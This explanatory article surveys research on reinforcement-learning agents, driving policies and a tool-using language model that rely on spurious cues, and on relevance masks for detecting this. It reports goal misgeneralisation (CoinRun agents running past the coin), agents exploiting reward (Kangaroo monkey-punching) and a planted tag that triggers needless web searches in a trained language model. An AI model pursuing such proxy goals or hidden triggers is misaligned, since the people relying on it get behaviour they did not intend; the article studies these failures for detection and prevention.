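# Using an agent's own relevance masks to detect reliance on spurious cues

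## What is a relevance mask, and when is a cue spurious?

A relevance mask is a map that gives each part of an observation a weight from 0 to 1 according to how much an agent's behaviour depends on it. These masks are used in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. Researchers can learn a mask from the agent itself, without human labels for the objects that matter, and they use it mainly to find out which parts of an image a trained agent relies on.

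One use of relevance masks is to catch agents that do well for the wrong reason. A *spurious cue* is a feature that correlates with reward or with the right action in training but may not elsewhere. For example, a scoreboard, a patch of background or some unrelated object may happen to accompany success, and an agent can learn to follow it. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses a spurious cue, works in training and fails when the correlation breaks. Whether a mask can reveal a shortcut depends on how faithfully it describes the agent and on what "relevant" means.

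### A pit and a timer

In a side-scrolling video game, an agent controls a character that runs to the right past pits and walls while a timer in the corner of the screen counts the seconds. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, here the screen image. The game's underlying *state* is the positions and speeds of everything in it. The agent chooses an *action*, such as running or jumping, and the game returns a *reward*, say one point for each metre gained. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into a probability for each action.

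The *return* is the sum of future rewards, with later ones usually counting for less. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the standard formula, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, and the formula for the return has no term for pits or timers.

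Suppose the game has no randomness, and a pit appears in the training level just as the timer reads 12 if the character runs at its usual pace. An agent can learn to jump either when the pit appears or when the timer reads 12, and it will earn the same return. The pit is a *goal-relevant feature*, one that the intended task requires the agent to use in training and elsewhere. The timer is a spurious cue. This example simplifies a real case from *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, in which Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found that an agent trained on the game Sonic the Hedgehog relied on the scoreboard and timer.

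A mask for this game is a second image, the same height and width as the game image, with a weight from 0 to 1 at every pixel. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied the two images pixel by pixel, so a pixel keeps its full brightness at weight 1, keeps half at 0.5 and turns black at 0. They fitted the mask to let through as little of the game image as possible while keeping the agent's actions the same as on the full image.

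*Action matching* fits a mask so that the agent's actions stay the same on the masked input, while *reward matching* requires only that the agent earn the same reward. Shi and colleagues fitted their mask to a frozen policy after training, so it is a *post hoc mask*. A *built-in mask* is learned together with the policy, which sees only what the mask lets through. A *saliency map* can look much like a mask, but it is a heat map of how strongly the agent's output responds to changes in each part of the input. It doesn't necessarily show whether the agent could play using only the bright parts. With a mask, one can test this by feeding the masked image to the agent.

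### Three meanings of "relevant"

A feature can be relevant in three senses. The agent may use it, so that changing the feature changes how the agent acts. The feature may suffice for the reward in training, so that some agent could earn the full training return from that feature alone. Or the intended goal may require it, in the training levels and in every other level where the agent should work. The agent that jumps by the clock uses the timer, which suffices in training but is not required by the goal. This agent ignores the pit, which the goal requires it to attend to and which would also have sufficed in training.

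Work on explaining ordinary prediction models has already separated use from sufficiency. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model received age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then divided the credit for its predictions among the features with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. One version of the method gave body mass index no credit because the model never used it. Another gave it some because it correlates with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues defended both answers, because a rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model uses, while a biologist looking for disease genes wants to know what is informative in the data.

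In a related distinction for reinforcement learning, Beechey and colleagues (2025) distinguished explanations of an agent's behaviour, meaning its choice of action, from explanations of its outcomes, such as the reward it collects. They argued that earlier Shapley-based work had often conflated the two. The same distinction applies to the two ways of fitting a mask, since action matching concerns what the agent uses and reward matching concerns what is enough for this agent to keep its score.

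Neither is very informative about the goal, and the usual preference for small masks does not help. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, described this problem in a setting without agents. They called a feature *strongly relevant* if removing it always reduces accuracy, and *weakly relevant* if it can contribute to accuracy only when certain other features are absent. When two features carry the same information, as the pit and the timer do during training, a learner can drop either one but must keep the other. John and colleagues also considered an algorithm that looks for the smallest set of features that determines the right answer. Given patient records that include social security numbers, it would select only the number, because the number identifies every patient in the training set. A diagnosis rule based on that number would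 be useless for new patients.

The field's vocabulary can hide this gap. Shi and colleagues called a feature "task-relevant" when keeping it preserved the agent's actions, and they noted that the analysis works for bad policies as well as good ones. By that definition, the timer is task-relevant for an agent that uses it to decide when to jump. This correctly describes the agent but doesn't establish whether it should use the timer. Fitting the mask better can't settle that question, because the agent's actions and training rewards don't show what the designer wanted in levels the agent has never played.

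### The further standard

Calling a cue spurious requires a standard from outside the mask. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious if it is between the target and a feature that isn't relevant for solving the task "in the intended way", even if the correlation is perfect.

The survey's example is a set of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The background is spurious if the task is to classify the birds by their bodies, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the background becomes relevant and the plumage spurious, even though the photographs are the same. Similarly, the timer in the game would become goal-relevant if every level had a gate that opened at 30 seconds.

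In practice, researchers use several standards for judging whether a correlation is spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 65 papers and found very few that used the formal causal definition from statistics, by which a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. In most of the papers, researchers objected to a correlation for one of four other reasons: it had nothing to do with the task, it did not carry over to new data, a human would not have used it, or it was socially harmful.

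These standards can give different answers. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night are correlated because the moon drives both. Neither causes the other, but the correlation is stable, and a tide forecast could use it. A human expert who has memorised a level may well jump by the clock, so relying on the timer could count as human-like even though it would fail on new levels. The definition of a spurious cue adopted above combines the intended task with behaviour outside training, so someone has to state the task before the definition can be applied.

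### One observation, two parts

Song and colleagues gave the problem a simple mathematical form in 2019. Let *s* be the state of the game and let θ stand for the level. The agent's observation is

*observation* = *h*( *f*(*s*), *g*θ(*s*) ).

The function *f* is the same in every level and renders what matters, such as the character, the monsters and the items. The function *g* varies with the level and renders the rest, such as backgrounds and textures, and *h* combines the two into one image. Both *f* and *g* depend on the state, so both can carry information about what to do next. The timer belongs with *g* because, although its digits look alike in every level, a reading of 12 coincides with a pit in one level and flat ground in another. Song and colleagues kept the game's rules and rewards identical across levels and varied only *g*. A policy that ignores *g* must therefore earn the same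 return in every level, and any drop on a new level comes from relying on *g*.

Their clearest example is linear. The state is a list of numbers, which *f* and *g* each re-encode without losing anything needed to choose the best action. The agent sees both encodings side by side, by default 100 numbers from *f* and 1,000 from *g*. The policy multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Exactly one policy is best across all possible levels, and it gives every number from *g* a weight of zero.

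With a single training level, there are infinitely many best policies. Suppose the right action in some state is a push of strength 10. A policy can take all 10 from *f*, 3 from *f* and 7 from *g*, or all 10 from *g*. If a share α comes from *f* and the remaining 1 − α from *g*, every value of α produces the same actions in every state of that level, and so the same score. In a new level, *g* encodes the state differently, so the share from *g* becomes noise and only the share from *f* is still right.

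Training longer on the one level does not fix this. Taking weight off *g* and adding the same amount to *f* leaves every action unchanged, so the training loss has no slope in that direction. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step down the slope, therefore never moves along it, and the final split depends on the agent's starting weights. Song and colleagues solved a one-step version of the problem exactly and found that if all weights start at zero, training on one level ends with half the weight on *f*.

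More levels do help. With *m* levels whose *g* encodings do not overlap, the share on *f* rises to *m*/(*m* + 1), or ten elevenths for ten levels. When *g* has many more dimensions than the state, the average cost on new levels is, by their formula, about 1/(*m* + 1)² of the cost of doing nothing. That is a quarter after one level and roughly one per cent after ten. Random starting weights add to the error. Extra levels help only if their *g* differs, since only a level with a different *g* can penalise weight on the old one.

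In a related test, Song and colleagues gave image-processing networks only the output of *g*. One common network could learn 30 training levels this way, but not 50. A second could learn 2 but not 5, and a larger variant of the second could not learn even 2. Whether a spurious cue is enough for training therefore depends on the number of levels and the network, as well as on the cue.

### What training data leave open

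If a cue and the goal always occur together in the data, we cannot distinguish them from those data alone. Bell and Wang note more generally that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one training finds. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for reinforcement learning. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to go to the corner. In the paper's terms, a level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training on that level never gives a signal against pursuing the proxy.

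A few exceptions in the data may not be enough either, because real training stops short of the optimum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that, with returns scaled between 0 and 1, if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than that shortfall, then some policy that close to the optimum pursues the proxy everywhere. For example, if training accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best return, and the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of a hundred, a mouse that always runs to the corner can pass. The theorem doesn't establish how often training will find such a policy.

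Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, which are soon mazes with the cheese somewhere else. In their experiments, such methods were better than random level sampling at keeping agents from pursuing the proxy, though not in every case. The remedy requires distinguishing levels to train on and a correct reward in those levels. If every accessible level is non-distinguishing, they say, other assumptions may be necessary.

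An agent can also create the correlation through its own habits. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a maze in which a coloured signal at the start indicates which of two goals to visit. Once the agent always takes one path for green and another for purple, it can infer the colour from its location and no longer needs to remember the signal. When ice on the floor pushed trained agents from one path to the other, they could no longer choose the correct goal. Suau and colleagues distinguish information that is sufficient in the states a given policy visits from information that is sufficient in all states. They also note that under a fixed policy a timer can substitute for the agent's state, as happens with the pit at 12.

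Whether agents picked up the habit in these experiments depended on the breadth of their experience. Those that learned only from their current behaviour did, while those that also replayed a large store of older experience did not. Shrinking that store from 100,000 steps to 10,000 brought the habit back.

Later work found that the learning rule matters too. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) used a corridor in which the agent must fetch a key before opening a door. The agent can see whether it holds the key, but on its usual route its location gives the same information. An agent that relies on location alone will try the door even when placed beside it without the key. Agents that learned from the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much better it is than the average for the situation, relied on location less than agents that learned from raw action values. According to Suau's analysis, learning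 from the advantage gives more influence to rare events in training, such as arriving somewhere without the key, so it helps only if such events occur.

In the side-scrolling game, an agent that relies on the pit and an agent that relies on the timer can produce identical training records, with the same frames, jumps and score. A relevance mask depends on the agent as well as the record, so a faithful mask could still distinguish the two. It would put its weight on the pit for the first agent and on the timer for the second.

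## Which game-playing agents have relied on the wrong cue?

### On-screen scores and timers

In the 2019 Sonic study behind the pit-and-timer example, Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of the game, rewarding them for moving right, until the reward reached 5,000. They then made saliency maps, which highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top-left corner of the screen, as well as clouds and background textures. Like the timer, the background correlates with progress, because it slides left as the character runs right.

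Song and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, agents that saw only the scoreboard still reached a training reward of 5,000, so the scoreboard alone is sufficient for the training levels. In the second, they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and tested the agents on 11 unseen levels. Mean test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one common image-processing network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between training runs. The gains are two to three times the standard deviation, but only about 10 per cent. Neither experiment changed the scoreboard for an agent that had already trained with it, so the direct evidence that the original agents used it comes from the saliency maps.

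A score display can also become a shortcut for a *reward model*, a network that learns to predict reward and can replace a hand-written reward function. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained reward models for Atari games on recordings of expert play. They blurred one patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the predicted reward changed. The prediction depended most consistently on the ball in Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, and on the score display in Seaquest, a submarine game.

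Seaquest and Breakout both show a score. Seaquest changes the digits in the same step as it gives the reward, so a network can predict the reward by detecting changed pixels in the display, without reading the numbers. Breakout changes the digits one step later, too late to help predict that reward. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen, the Breakout model's predictions stayed correct, but the Seaquest model's became much noisier.

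Agents trained on the noisy Seaquest predictions learned to play better than chance. With the score removed, they earned 540 points, against 934 for agents trained on the true reward. With the score visible, they earned 712, against 1,746. The reward model depended on the score display, but that dependence alone doesn't predict how well an agent trained on the model will play.

Michaud and colleagues studied a reward model in a small grid world, where an agent earns one point for stepping onto a goal block. The model had learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if none was, which works in training because the agent hides the block by standing on it. They confirmed this rule with hand-made images. When they deleted the block, the output was close to 1, and when they showed many blocks in an image whose correct reward was 1, the output was negative. Even so, when they placed goal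 blocks in two corners, agents trained on this reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The program controlling the opponent makes its paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) recorded the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball over 100,000 frames of random play and found a 99.6 per cent correlation. An agent can therefore position its paddle using the opponent's and largely ignore the ball.

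Delfosse and colleagues discovered this with agents designed to be readable. Such an agent receives a list of the objects on screen, computes relations such as the distance between two of them, and chooses its action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. In Pong, the agent based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The researchers suggest that the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable signal than the ball, because the ball flickers on screen.

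Saliency maps had not revealed the problem. For ordinary agents that learn from pixels, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they also would for an agent that tracks the ball and aims past its opponent. But when Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while leaving it in play, both the readable agents and the pixel agents fell to the level of random play.

Hiding the opponent also makes the screen look unlike anything in training, which could disrupt even an agent that doesn't rely on the shortcut. A second test keeps the opponent's paddle visible but breaks the correlation by making the opponent stand still after it returns the ball. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this "lazy enemy" test on agents from six training algorithms. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. Agents trained with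 PPO, a widely used algorithm, fell from 18 to −15, and agents from four other algorithms ended between −13 and −18. The shortcut is therefore common but not inevitable, since agents trained with IMPALA started lower, at 9, and fell only to 6.

Two other results show that the altered game is playable and that the opponent's paddle isn't needed. In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the readable agents' list of objects, and the agents learned to play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025), agents that saw only masked images of the game's objects scored between 8 and 20 against the lazy opponent, while a pixel agent's score fell from 21 to −4. That score fell less than those of the PPO agents above, although the agent used the same algorithm,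 so how strongly agents rely on the paddle may vary between training set-ups.

### Simplified Atari games

The lazy opponent is one of more than 200 changes to Atari games that Delfosse and colleagues released in 2025. The changes work by editing the game's memory while it runs. Earlier tests had mostly made games harder, and an agent that fails a harder game may simply lack the skill. Delfosse and colleagues therefore chose changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged.

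To check this, they had each person learn one of 15 games, play it for 15 minutes and then play a changed version. The final data covered 128 participants. People improved on 13 of the 15 games, but did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it rearranged the maze. Agents mostly got worse, and even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

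The table gives some of the scores before and after the change. The averages leave out the highest and lowest quarter of each set of runs.

| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
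| Boxing | Player's boxer turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels right | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

Many of the agents scored far higher in the original games than the human players, who were not experts and had practised for only 10 to 15 minutes. The human scores are therefore useful mainly for showing whether a change makes a game harder. People who have learned to cross the road in Freeway find it easier when the cars stop, so an agent that can no longer cross must have relied on something other than a general ability to avoid cars.

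Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. That is plausible, but a drop in score doesn't show which cue an agent used, and it means different things in different games. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but the 2024 work had already found that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Agents trained on those points learn to punch monkeys, so they score nothing once the monkeys are gone. The problem is that the reward favours the wrong behaviour, even in training, and the agents need not be relying on a spurious cue.

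Breakout gives a more specific result because the researchers recoloured objects separately. Turning all the bricks red left the PPO agents' score roughly unchanged, at 413, while turning the paddle and ball red cut it to 4. The agents depended on the appearance of the paddle and ball, which are the objects a player should follow. Pong is the only game in these tests with an independent account of the cue, which comes from the decision trees.

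*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on this method by also measuring attention to labelled objects. In Breakout, it tests ten agents per algorithm after every million training steps, recolouring either the bricks or the score display and the wall above. *JAXtari* (2026) presents a rewrite of the Atari games that gives researchers direct access to the rules and the objects on screen. It restates the conclusion that high scores often come from shortcuts and calls for controlled changes to object positions and game rules.

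### The coin at the end of the level

A cue can also be a position or a direction. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the character starts at the far left and the only reward comes from a coin at the far right. Levels vary widely in layout and difficulty, but reaching the coin always coincides with reaching the end of the level.

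Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

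The success rate alone can make this failure look smaller than it is, because a moved coin often lies in the agent's path. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 percentage points could come simply from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

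The coin is usually next to a wall, so an agent that runs to the end could be heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested which by making the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

The agent's *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, behaved differently. It gave its highest estimates when the character was touching the wall. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, adding or removing the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. A saliency map of the critic highlighted the wall at least as strongly as the coin. The policy and the critic had learned to rely on different cues in place of the coin, so an explanation of one would not have described the other.

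When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents ran past it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

Other tasks needed more varied training. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always in the top-right corner, and the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they retrained it with the cheese at random spots in a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

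In a third game, agents collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key increased the reward an agent could earn. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, agents still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally, an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top-right corner of the screen. Keys are relevant to the task, so they are not a spurious cue in themselves, but the agents did not adjust how many they collected when fewer were useful.

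### The yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, excluding cases in which the red line blocked the way). They concluded that the agent generalised by colour rather than by shape.

Later work found that "colour" was too broad a description of the cue. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) first noticed a flaw in the original test. The agent receives a much smaller image than people see, and the shrinking made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze without this problem and trained over 1,000 agents in it.

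Most of the first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many chose the line instead, while others still chose the gem. The agents differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the training levels.

The explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green with no blue. An agent can learn to find a yellow line by the red number, the green number or both. Against a black background, an agent that uses only the green number can't detect a red line but can detect a yellow gem, so to a person it appears to prefer colour to shape.

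Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this by training 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offering them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, agents that choose the green line should also choose the yellow gem over a red line. They tended to, but the first preference accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so shape may have mattered to it as well. The choice of colour channel explains much, but not all, of the original result.

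### A tag that triggers a web search

Similar shortcuts appear in agents that work with text. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, where search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where Python helps. The reward depended only on the final answer, so an unnecessary search did not reduce it unless the search led to a wrong answer.

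Yang and colleagues then added a planted cue to the factual questions, such as a made-up tag resembling a web index entry. After training, they gave the model mathematics problems with and without the tag. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model searched the web in 40.1 per cent of cases with the tag and 0.9 per cent without it. Its accuracy was nearly the same, at 83.0 per cent with the tag and 84.4 per cent without it, so a test of accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the shortcut.

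In the opposite arrangement, the researchers added code-like tags to the mathematics problems in training, but this hardly increased the model's use of Python on factual questions. They attribute this to the model not having learned a reliable habit of using Python that a tag could trigger. Its accuracy on mathematics barely changed during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent. The meaning of the tag also mattered. Code-like tags on the factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points.

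Yang and colleagues also varied the strength of the correlation, using an instruction about answer format as the cue. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the cue increased searching on two sets of mathematics problems. In an evenly mixed training set, a share of 50 per cent means the cue carries no information about the type of question.

| Share of cued training questions that were factual | DeepMath | GSM8K |
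|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect is clear at 80 per cent and largely gone at 70. This suggests a threshold, but the evidence is limited to one model, one cue and a single training run at each level. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold holds elsewhere.

In CoinRun, exceptions in 2 per cent of levels made a large difference, but here the shortcut persisted when 20 per cent of the cued examples contradicted it. One possible reason is that an agent that runs past a moved coin loses the reward, while a model that searches needlessly usually doesn't. Consistent with this, the cue's effect fell to 0.3 points or less when Yang and colleagues had a second language model judge each tool call and penalised the unnecessary ones.

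### Which of these cues could a mask mark?

Sonic's timer and clouds, Seaquest's score display and the tag in the language model's prompt each occupy a specific part of the input, and none of them is needed for the task. A mask that gave any of them high weights would immediately raise suspicion. The language model's mask would cover words instead of pixels.

The opponent's paddle in Pong also occupies a definite region, but weight on it is weak evidence of a wrong cue, since a good player might watch the opponent. A low weight on the ball would be stronger evidence. A saliency map can highlight the ball even if the agent barely responds to it, whereas a mask fitted to reproduce the agent's actions could leave it out. A mask that kept only the two paddles would show that the agent was relying on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

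With the yellow gem, the agent uses the right region of the image, but it is unclear which property of the gem it relies on. An agent that finds the goal by its shape and one that finds it by its green-channel value both need the same patch of the image, so a mask with one weight per pixel could look the same for both. A separate weight for each colour channel would show whether the agent relies on red or green, but not whether it relies on colour or shape. The recoloured ball in Breakout presents the same difficulty, because a mask that correctly puts weight on the ball does not show that the agent will fail when the ball turns red.

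Some cues do not correspond to any region of the screen. The grid-world reward model responded to the absence of a goal block, which could be anywhere on the screen. The CoinRun agent moved right, and a mask cannot highlight a direction. A mask for that agent should keep the obstacles and enemies, which it still avoids, but could drop the coin. The mask would otherwise look sensible, so only someone who already knew that the coin was the goal would notice that it was missing.

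## Which driving systems and robots have relied on the wrong cue?

The game-playing agents learned mostly from reward. Driving systems and robots often use *imitation learning* instead, in which a policy learns to copy the recorded actions of an expert, either a person or a program. In the simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, each training example pairs an observation with the expert's action, and training reduces the average difference between the policy's actions and the expert's.

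After training, the policy's own actions determine what it observes next. A small steering error can bring a car to a position the expert never visited, where the policy has no examples to copy and is more likely to err again. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, gives the standard bound, in which a policy that errs at a rate ε per step on the expert's recordings can accumulate extra loss in proportion to T²ε over T steps. At 20 decisions a second, one minute of driving is 1,200 steps. A low error on recordings, even ones held back from training, therefore doesn't show that a policy can drive.

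### Why past actions predict the next one

An expert's actions rarely change from one step to the next. A driver waiting at a red light brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) used this example in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* to explain what they named the *copycat problem*. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action is wrong only at the step where the light changes, so it has almost no error on the recordings. When the policy drives the car itself, it repeats its own previous action, so it keeps braking after the light turns green.

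A driving policy can rely on its previous action as a cue even if it doesn't receive past actions as an input. Designers often supply several recent images because a single image can't show how fast other cars are moving. The policy can work out what its own car has just done from two consecutive images. The previous action is thus a non-visual cue that leaves traces in the images.

Wen and colleagues looked for copycats, policies that rely on their own past actions, in six simulated robot-control tasks. For both the expert and a policy trained to imitate it, they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. The imitators were more predictable than the experts on all six tasks. For a simulated humanoid, the network's mean squared error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.02 for the imitator. Imitators that were more predictable relative to their experts tended to earn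 less reward. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended, and some simulated cheetahs never moved from their resting position.

*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, a second paper by Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), gave a rough condition for when training will favour a copycat. Here ε is the share of frames that are *changepoints*, where earlier actions do not predict the expert's next one. If a copycat has an error of 1 at changepoints and 0 elsewhere, its average error is ε. The best-driving policy also has some error on the recordings, because training is imperfect and good driving need not match the expert exactly. If that error exceeds ε, the copycat fits the recordings better. For example, if one frame in 100 is a changepoint, a copycat has an average error of 0.01 and fits better than a best-driving policy with an error of 0.02. Collecting more recordings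 of the same kind doesn't help, because the share of changepoints stays the same.

Their remedy artificially raises that share. They train a copycat network on past actions alone, measure its error at each frame, and give frames with large errors more weight when training the driving policy. They tested it in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, on 100 set journeys through dense traffic. The table shows the percentage of journeys completed.

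| What the policy receives | With the car's speed | Without the car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Latest image only | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Recent images as well | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| Recent images, with extra weight on changepoints | 43.4 | 36.8 |

Earlier images made the policy worse when it was already given the car's speed, but much better when it wasn't. These images contain information needed for driving, but also information that lets the policy copy its last action. A mask could put high weight on an earlier frame whether the policy was using it to estimate another car's speed or to infer its own last action, so the weight alone would not show which.

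### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example of a driving shortcut, as an illustration rather than an experiment. A camera inside a car sees both the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up when the driver brakes. A policy trained on these images learns to brake when the indicator is on. A second policy, trained on the same images with the dashboard covered, has to respond to pedestrians and drives well. The indicator is an effect of braking, and it predicts braking only because drivers usually brake for more than one time step.

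*Causal confusion* means mistaking an effect or correlate of the expert's action for a cause of it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) attributes both the braking and the brake light to a hidden common cause, the hazard that made the expert brake. As de Haan and colleagues point out, an intervention would separate the braking from the light. If someone switched the light on by hand, the expert would not brake.

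The brake light occupies a small, fixed region of the image, so reliance on it is easy to see in a mask. De Haan and colleagues planted similar cues in their experiments. In three Atari games, they drew a number on the screen that stood for the previous action. In two simpler control tasks, where the policy receives a list of measurements instead of an image, they added the previous action to the list. Policies with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy that saw the number had a lower error on held-out recordings than the policy that didn't, but earned less reward.

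In 2019, Wang, Devin and colleagues published results from driving on the realistic streets of the game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one without them. When driving, however, it needed more interventions on average (2.94 against 1.30) and had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The collision counts varied widely, with standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55 respectively. These results are consistent with causal confusion, but they don't identify the cue that the policy used.

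De Haan and colleagues also proposed a way to find the true causes. Suppose the observation consists of *n* separate variables. Each may or may not influence the expert, so there are 2ⁿ possible *causal graphs*, and a string *G* of *n* zeros and ones can represent each of them. The method has two stages:

1. A single network learns to imitate the expert while training switches variables off at random. At each step it draws a new *G*, multiplies every variable by its 0 or 1, and gives the network the result together with *G*. The network thereby learns a policy for every graph at once.
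2. The network then acts in the environment under different choices of *G*. A linear regression estimates how much each variable adds to the total reward, and the method tries promising graphs more often. In the end it keeps the most probable one.

The second stage can also collect the expert's actions in situations where the policies disagree most. For the Atari images, de Haan and colleagues first trained a separate network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which served as the variables.

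On the two simple control tasks, the method found the correct graph after tens of episodes. On Pong and the driving game Up'n Down, it raised the reward to the level of a policy trained on compressed images without the planted number. It also raised the reward on the third game, Enduro. The researchers then replaced the variables the method had rejected in Pong with random values and turned the result back into images. The planted number changed or became unreadable, while the ball and paddles stayed the same. Asking the expert did not work on the Atari games.

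The string *G* resembles a relevance mask whose weights can only be 0 or 1, but it describes what a successful policy needs rather than what the original, confused policy used. This is because the method chooses *G* by the reward that its policies earn when they act for themselves, which breaks the correlation in the recordings. The method also depends on having sensible variables to switch off. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the three variables of one control task so that each contained a mixture of all three, the reward fell from −137 to −145, and from −140 to −165 when the method queried the expert.

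### Cars that stay stopped

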